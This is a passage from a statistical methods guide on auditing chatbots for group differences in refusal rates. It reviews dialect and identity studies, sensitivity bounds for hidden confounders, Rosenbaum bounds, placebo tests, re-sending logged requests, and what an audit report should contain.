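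Khorramrouz and Levy also used half of the templates to test combinations of groups. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate well above that for the nationality or religion alone. Combining a frequently refused nationality or religion with men or women usually gave a rate between those for the two separate groups. The effect of naming a group therefore depends on what else the request mentions, so an auditor can't simply add the effects of nationality and gender.

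Dialect can also be part of the material a user asks about. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and laziness, using 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAVE and one in standard English. Llama-3.1-8B refused to rate 42% of the AAVE tweets and 39% of the standard English ones, while DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model hardly ever refused.

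The 3-point gap is weak evidence of a reaction to dialect. It is about two standard errors from zero if we count each tweet once and treat the two sets as independent. Llama's refusals typically included an objection to profiling or judging people, which is a sensible reason not to rate a stranger's intelligence from a tweet. The instruction around the tweet was in standard English for both sets, so the experiment doesn't show how Llama responds to users who write in AAVE.

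When Llama was asked to rate both versions of a tweet side by side, the refusal rate was 11% for each dialect. These rates, which Kondapally and colleagues describe as symmetric, had to be equal because a single reply covered both versions and any refusal counted against both dialects. The team later trained Llama to give the two versions the same ratings. Refusals of single tweets then fell sharply, to 5.5% for AAVE and 2.9% for standard English, but the gap of 2.6 points was nearly as large as before.

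### Which gaps would survive a paraphrase baseline

None of these studies compares its refusal gaps with the effect of harmless rewording of the same size. Some include partial checks, which the table lists.

| Study | What changed | Models | Refusal result | Check on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dialect vs Demographics* | User's stated race or nationality | Gemma 3 | Black 28.9%, White 20.7%, Singaporean 18.8% | None |
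| *Dialect vs Demographics* | User's dialect | Gemma 3 | AAVE 5.4%, standard English 4.5%, Singapore English 0.8% | None |
| Amiri-Margavi and colleagues | User's stated age, gender and origin | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 | No refusals | No gap to check |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | User's education, English and country | GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 | Information withheld more often from less educated and foreign users | Biographies from two kinds of source |
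| Li and colleagues | User's stated politics | GPT-3.5 | Right-leaning requests: liberals 76%, conservatives 44% | Second sets of introductions for two races |
| *No for Some, Yes for Others* | Persona to imitate | 16 open models | Black 14.7%, White 12.3%, man 4.3% | Nine wordings |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | Target of a hostile request | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 | High for Mexicans, Jews and Muslims, low for Americans and Taoists | Two terms for Jewish people |
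| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect of a tweet to rate | Llama 3.1 | AAVE 42%, standard English 39% | None |

The political gaps in GPT-3.5 would very probably remain after adjusting for wording. They are about 30 points and reverse direction with the slant of the request, and random differences in wording would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The check with second sets of introductions also found no significant effect of wording on political requests, but it covered only two races and did not include the liberal and conservative introductions.

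The differences between targets of hostile requests also look robust. Changing the target alters only a word or two, and several differences appeared in all three models. In a small paraphrase test, Khorramrouz and Levy replaced "Jews" with "Jewish people", and the results did not change significantly.

In the persona study, the difference between naming a race and naming a gender is probably real too, since it is about 8 points on average and the prompts used nine wordings. The smaller gap between the Black and White personas is less certain because the wordings varied the question and the answer format but not the description of each persona.

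The 8.3-point gap between Black and White users of Gemma is harder to judge. Every prompt used the same introduction, so any accidental effect of its wording would appear in all 2,201 comparisons. If harmless one-word changes to the introduction typically moved the refusal rate by more than about 4 points, an 8.3-point change would not stand out. Changing "White" to "Singaporean" moved the rate by only 1.9 points, which suggests that the 8.3-point gap would still stand out. But adding the introduction moved the rate by 16 points, so Gemma was clearly sensitive to what came before the unfinished sentence. Repeating the test with a dozen differently worded introductions would take little compute and would largely settle whether the gap depends on the wording.

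The dialect results are the least likely to remain after allowing for the effect of paraphrasing. AAVE made no clear difference to Gemma's refusals, and the lower rate for Singapore English comes from a single instruction that changed most of the words. The tweets in the Llama study also differ in many words, and the gap was barely distinguishable from zero even without that allowance.

The newest models in the table date from 2025, so its refusal rates do not describe chatbots released in the second half of 2026. Results also varied widely between models of the same age, such as Gemma and Qwen in *Dialect vs Demographics*, so an auditor has to test the model and version that people use.

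## Testing for hidden influences and comparing the two kinds of estimate

An auditor who estimates θ from a log can rarely be sure that the controls include every confounder. The log may lack the system prompt, or the embedding may fail to capture a difference between requests that affects whether the chatbot refuses. The auditor can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result, and can also test the result by resending the same requests in an experiment.

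### How far a hidden factor can move θ

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, show that leaving a factor out of a partially linear model changes θ by at most

√(R_Y × R_D / (1 − R_D)) × S.

R_Y is the share of the remaining variation in refusals that the hidden factor explains, once the model includes the group and the controls. R_D is the share of the remaining variation in the group that it explains, once the model includes the controls. S is a scale that the auditor can estimate from the log:

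S = √(remaining variance of refusals / remaining variance of the group).

The formula has the same structure as the formula for the bias from an incomplete embedding. In the invented log, the two variances are 0.066 and 0.234, so S is about 0.53. The table shows the largest possible change in θ, in percentage points.

| Share of refusal variation explained | Explains 1% of group variation | Explains 4.3% | Explains 10% |
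|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 4.3% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

A hidden factor that explains about 4.3% of each could therefore reduce the estimate of 2.32 points to zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this percentage a robustness value. They also recommend allowing for sampling error by calculating how strong the factor must be to bring the lower confidence limit to zero. With a standard error of 0.38 and a one-sided 5% test, a factor that explains about 3.1% of each would be enough.

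Suppose, for example, that the log omits attached files, and that 5% of A's requests and 10% of B's have one, whatever the requests are about. If an attachment raises the chance of a refusal by 10 points, leaving it out adds half a point to θ. Attachments would explain 1.0% of the remaining variation in refusals and 0.9% of the remaining variation in the group. For those percentages, the formula limits the change in θ to 0.51 points, so a factor that sounds modest can come very close to the limit.

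A robustness value can also be misleading, because a hidden factor may be more strongly related to the group than to refusals, or the reverse. In the earlier example, mentions of a medicine explained roughly a quarter of the variation in the group but only about 0.03% of the variation in refusals, yet leaving them out added half a point to θ. A hidden factor that explains a quarter of the group variation could account for all 2.32 points by explaining just 0.6% of the variation in refusals. The auditor should therefore publish a table like the one above along with the robustness value.

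Collecting more requests does not help, since S doesn't depend on the size of the log. Poor overlap makes the estimate more sensitive to hidden factors. If every group propensity were 0.02 or 0.98, S would rise to 1.8, and a factor that explained 1.3% of each could reduce an estimate of 2.32 points to zero.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the hidden factor shifts refusals and group membership in step. That assumption may not hold. Suppose B's users send more very short messages and more very long ones, while the chatbot's refusals rise steadily with length. Length then helps to predict both the group and refusals, but most of the bias cancels. If the errors in the two predictions have a correlation of ρ, the auditor can multiply the limit by |ρ|. If ρ is 0.5, the robustness value for the invented log would rise from 4.3% to 8.3%.

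Auditors can also put an upper bound on R_Y for chatbots in a way they can't for human decision-makers. Some of the variation in refusals comes from the chatbot's random draws, which no hidden factor can explain. An auditor can measure this random variation by sending each request several times with identical input, then rule out any R_Y that would require a hidden factor to explain it.

The formula for the average effect on B's requests has the same form, but R_D has a different meaning. It depends on how much the hidden factor increases the average odds that a request came from B, so the auditor has to recalculate both S and the robustness value.

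### Judging the limits by deleting known controls

An auditor can estimate how strong a hidden factor might plausibly be by deleting a control that the log contains, refitting both prediction models, and measuring what changes. The auditor needs this benchmark because R_Y and R_D are unobservable for a factor missing from the log.

The invented log has only one control, the label "benign" or "sensitive". Deleting it raises θ from 2.3 to 8.2 points, the unexplained variance of refusals by 20%, and the unexplained variance of the group by 7%. Chernozhukov and colleagues use the two variance increases as R_Y and R_D for a hidden factor as strong as the deleted control, which could move θ by up to 6.3 points. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues suggest also reporting the smallest multiple of this benchmark that would change the conclusion. Here that multiple is 0.38, so a hidden factor a little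 over a third as strong as the label could reduce θ to zero.

Whether that is worrying depends on what the controls leave out. If they already include a good embedding and a moderation score, probably nothing else in the text matters a third as much as whether a request is sensitive. But an employer's instruction to decline medical questions could easily matter that much if the log lacks system prompts.

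Chernozhukov and colleagues reason this way about American retirement savings plans. They estimate that being eligible for a plan raises household wealth by about $9,000, with a robustness value of 5.4% after allowing for sampling error. Their main worry is that some employers add money to the plan. They judge that such differences between firms could explain at most about 4% of the remaining variation in wealth and 3% in eligibility. Hidden differences of that size could make the estimate wrong by up to $4,196, but its lower confidence limit would still be $2,497. A hidden factor as strong as income could overturn the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. They find it hard to imagine a feature of a firm that explains more about people's choice of job than income does.

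Gaebler and colleagues applied an earlier version of the method, for linear regression, to their data on prosecutors. After adjustment, men were 2.5 percentage points more likely than women to face charges, and the estimate for race was −0.8 points. A hidden factor as strong as criminal history could not have changed the sign of either estimate, but one as strong as the alleged offence could have changed the sign for race and nearly changed it for gender. In their most extreme scenario, the racial gap could have been more than 13 points. They acknowledged that they relied partly on judgement in concluding that the effects were limited.

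A change of sign means little for an estimate as close to zero as −0.8. A more useful question is how strong a hidden factor would have to be to conceal a gap that matters. If an auditor of the invented log had found a θ of zero, a factor that explained 3.7% of each kind of variation could have hidden a true effect of 2 points. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a threshold that matters for the decision.

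The auditor should delete related controls together. A moderation score and an embedding contain much of the same information, so deleting only the score may change nothing, even though the riskiness of requests matters a lot. For text, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues suggest deleting a whole source of information. An auditor could drop everything the user pasted in, keep only the typed question, and then ask whether the parts of the input missing from the data could matter as much as the pasted text.

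### Rosenbaum's bound for matched requests

Some auditors match similar requests instead of running a regression. They usually use a calculation that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed in the 1980s.

Suppose an auditor of the invented log matches 7,000 benign and 1,000 sensitive requests from B with requests of the same kind from A. We can learn about a difference only from pairs in which the chatbot refused one request and answered the other. On average there would be 844 such pairs, and the refused request would be B's in 512 of them. If the signal had no effect and the matching were perfect, we would expect the refused request to be B's in about 422.

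Rosenbaum's bound allows for imperfect matching, in which a hidden factor makes the odds of coming from B up to Γ times as high for one request in a pair as for the other. In the worst case, the chatbot always refuses the request with the higher odds, and the expected share of pairs in which the refused request is B's rises from a half to Γ/(1 + Γ). With a Γ of 1.2, the expected number of such pairs is 460, and 512 is still significantly more. At about 1.37, the expected number is 488, and the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level. The finding therefore remains significant under any hidden factor that changes the odds by less than about 37%.

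Γ limits the largest change in the odds for any request, while R_D is an average over all requests in the log. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, the hidden factor follows a bell curve and weakly affects who receives the treatment. A few people have extreme values of the factor, so the change in the odds has no limit and Γ is infinite. But the quantity corresponding to R_D is at most 0.5%, so the possible bias is small. Rosenbaum's bound also assumes the worst about how the factor affects the outcome, whereas the auditor can use what is known about refusals to set R_Y.

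An auditor who finds it easier to think in odds can convert them to shares of variation. Suppose learning the hidden factor would never multiply or divide a request's odds of coming from B by more than 1.5. A result in *Long Story Short* then implies that the factor explains at most 4% of the remaining group variation. A factor at that limit would have to explain about 4.6% of the remaining variation in refusals to erase the 2.32 points.

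A high Γ does not make up for matching on too few variables. In his study of how users react to refusals, Kireyev treats a Γ above 3 as strong and one below 1.5 as suggestive at best. Six of his 13 main combinations of model and data source had a Γ above 3, but in two of those six his main estimate could not be distinguished from zero. One of the two was GPT-4o-mini in ordinary traffic. When he matched conversations only on how risky the prompt was, Γ was 4.9 and a refusal appeared to make users 13 points less likely to continue. Adjusting for the text as well reduced the estimate to 1 point.

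All these calculations treat the refusal labels as correct, although labelling errors that differ between the groups can create a gap on their own. Kireyev calculated what share of the refusal labels would have to be wrong, in the worst case, to reverse each of his seven significant results. The shares ranged from 24% to 51%, at least twice the share on which his two labellers disagreed. But when he inserted wrong labels and repeated the full analysis for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, the result reversed at 18% instead of the calculated 32%, so repeating the analysis is safer than relying on the formula.

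### Placebo tests

A placebo test runs the whole analysis on a case where the true effect is zero. The test can use a group label the model never saw, such as the country WildChat infers from a user's IP address. If the wording of the requests does not reveal the country, the model cannot have reacted to it. A θ clearly different from zero then means the controls have missed some confounding.

A company that studies the effect of names could compare chats in which its chatbot had access to the name with chats in which it didn't. Suppose θ is 2.3 points with access and 1.9 points without. Most of the 2.3 points can't be a reaction to the name. The 0.4-point difference is a better estimate of the name's effect, if other influences are equally strong in both sets of chats. The 1.9 points could come from missing content or from another signal, such as dialect, so the company should repeat the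 test after removing requests that reveal the group in other ways.

Assigning group labels to users at random is a weaker test. Over many repetitions, the estimates should average zero, and their spread should roughly match the standard error. Checking this is a good way to catch programming mistakes, but it can't detect confounding because random labels are unrelated to what people ask.

A placebo estimate near zero is reassuring only if it is precise. With a standard error of 1 point, a placebo test could easily miss confounding as large as the effect under study.

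The paraphrase baseline works like a placebo in an experiment. Yang and colleagues used it to repeat an earlier study, Q-Pain, in which models decide whether to give pain treatment to patients described in 50 short case histories. They measured how the probability of denying treatment changed with the patient's race and gender, and then how it changed when they reworded the case or added a fixed sentence at the start, neither of which should matter. For nearly every demographic comparison with a significant effect, at least one of these harmless changes also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on race as the explanation, although the demographic effect could still be larger than the effect of the harmless change.

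### Sending the logged requests again

The most direct check on a log estimate is an experiment with the logged requests themselves:

1. Draw a random sample of first messages from the log, and rebuild as much of each original input as possible, including the system prompt and memory.
2. Send each request again in its original form, and compare the refusal rate with the one in the log. A large difference means that the model, its filters or some other part of the input has changed.
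3. Send each request with an A signal and with a B signal, in random order. If the budget allows only one reply per request, choose the signal at random.
4. Label the new replies with the same labeller and rules as the logged ones.
5. Calculate the effect for the same average as the log estimate.

The last step matters because the two methods can average over different requests and disagree for that reason alone. In the invented log, θ is 2.32 points, while an experiment on B's requests would give 2.6. The auditor should compare the experiment with the AIPW estimate for B's requests, or weight each request in the experiment by m(X)(1 − m(X)) to match θ.

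Comparing the two estimates also requires a standard error for their difference. The AIPW estimate for B's requests has a standard error of 0.54 points. Re-sending all 10,000 requests once under each identity would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.41 points if the refusals are as random as in the example. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance could explain a disagreement of up to 1.3 points.

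The auditor should use a computer to compare the two versions of every prompt before sending them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a set of 9,450 prompts that vary race, gender and age. Within each group of prompts that shared a gender and an age, only the race should have differed, but the wording differed in other ways in 1,729 of the 1,890 groups.

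No published study appears to have compared an estimate of unequal treatment from a language model's logs with an experiment on the same requests. Economists have made such comparisons elsewhere, and in the job training data described earlier, regression fell well short of the experimental result. Prosecutors have been studied with both methods. Gaebler and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 40,000 federal cases that found disparate treatment in charging, and an experiment with invented case files that found none. Because the two studies cover different places, we can't tell whether their results differ because of the methods or the prosecutors.

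### What to do when the estimates agree or disagree

In the table, "positive" means that the estimate shows more refusals for B and its confidence interval excludes zero.

| Log estimate | Experiment | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The chatbot reacts to the signal | Compare the sizes, find the requests with the largest effects, and repeat the experiment after a fix |
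| Positive | Not positive | Hidden content, or a signal that the experiment did not carry | Re-send the original inputs, then vary the other signals one at a time |
| Not positive | Positive | Offsetting effects, poor overlap, or controls that contain the signal | Estimate the effect on B's requests and by subject, check the overlap, and rewrite the text before embedding it |
| Not positive | Not positive | No effect, or one too small for either method to detect | Report the largest effect that the intervals allow, and test other signals and sensitive subjects |

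When the log estimate is positive but swapping names has no effect, re-sending the logged requests unchanged helps to locate the cause. In the invented log, the chatbot refused 13.0% of B's requests. If it refuses about 13% again, the cause is probably in the text. The auditor can then rewrite B's requests in A's dialect. A fall to 10.4% would point to the dialect, while an unchanged rate would point to content that the controls missed. If the chatbot refuses only 10.4% of the re-sent originals, the new inputs probably lack something that the logged ones had, such as a memory or a system prompt, unless the model has changed.

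Experiments can easily signal a user's group too weakly to detect its influence. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared how models' responses change when a prompt conveys the user's race in different ways. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but the changes for a single group had a correlation of only about 0.66 across different types of cue. Names and previous dialogue barely separated the groups, while explicit descriptions separated them somewhat more. These figures describe responses in general rather than refusals, but they are a good reason to distrust a null result from names alone.

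When only the experiment shows an effect, the auditor should first check which average the log estimate describes. In the offsetting case, θ was −0.08 points although the signal raised the refusal rate for B's requests by 1.6 points. Errors in the group labels also shrink log estimates. Another possibility is that the experiment delivers the signal more often than real use does. Names, for example, reach the chatbot in only a minority of chats, so their average effect in the log may be too small to detect. Both results would then be correct, and a developer would still have good reason to remove the reaction to names.

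Positive results from both the experiment and the log are strong evidence of disparate treatment, because confounding by content cannot explain the first and an artificial signal cannot explain the second. But the two estimates can share a source of error. For example, both will be too high if the labeller mistakes sympathetic answers for refusals and the chatbot writes more sympathetic answers for B's users.

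Two null results can also both be wrong for the same reason, for example if the labeller misses soft refusals. They don't rule out small effects either. An experiment that finds an effect of 0.1 percentage points with a standard error of 0.41 is compatible with an effect of up to 0.9 points, or 90 extra refusals per 10,000 requests. The auditor should decide before the experiment how small an effect must be to ignore.

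### What an audit report should state

Readers can check an audit only if the report gives them enough to repeat it or to find its weak points. Kireyev publishes a fixed set of diagnostics with every estimate. An auditor who cannot publish the conversations themselves can still release the derived data, as he did. An audit of user groups should report at least the following:

- the groups, the group signal, the average effect being estimated and the smallest gap that would matter, with a note of which choices the auditor made before seeing the results
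- the exact model version, the dates, the source of the requests, the number of requests and users in each group, and everything that filters or exclusions removed
- the definition of a refusal, separate counts of hard and soft refusals, the labeller and its instructions, and its accuracy for each group
- the parts of the model's input that the auditor did not have
- the controls, the embedding model, the length at which it cuts off text, and any rewriting or translation of the requests
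- the raw gap, θ and the average effect on B's requests, with standard errors clustered by user and the estimates from every division into folds
- how well each learner predicted refusals and the group, the distribution of group propensities and the effective sample size
- the scale S, the robustness value, a table of possible changes in θ, and the results of deleting each set of controls
- Γ and the matching rule, if the auditor matched requests, and the results of all placebo tests, including those that failed
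- for the experiment, both versions of every prompt or a representative sample, the place where the signal appeared, the model settings, and the refusal rate when the original requests were sent again
- the number of requests that the chatbot refused only under the A identity and only under the B identity, and the same counts for the paraphrase baseline
- the code and random seeds, and the labels and predictions for each request where privacy allows
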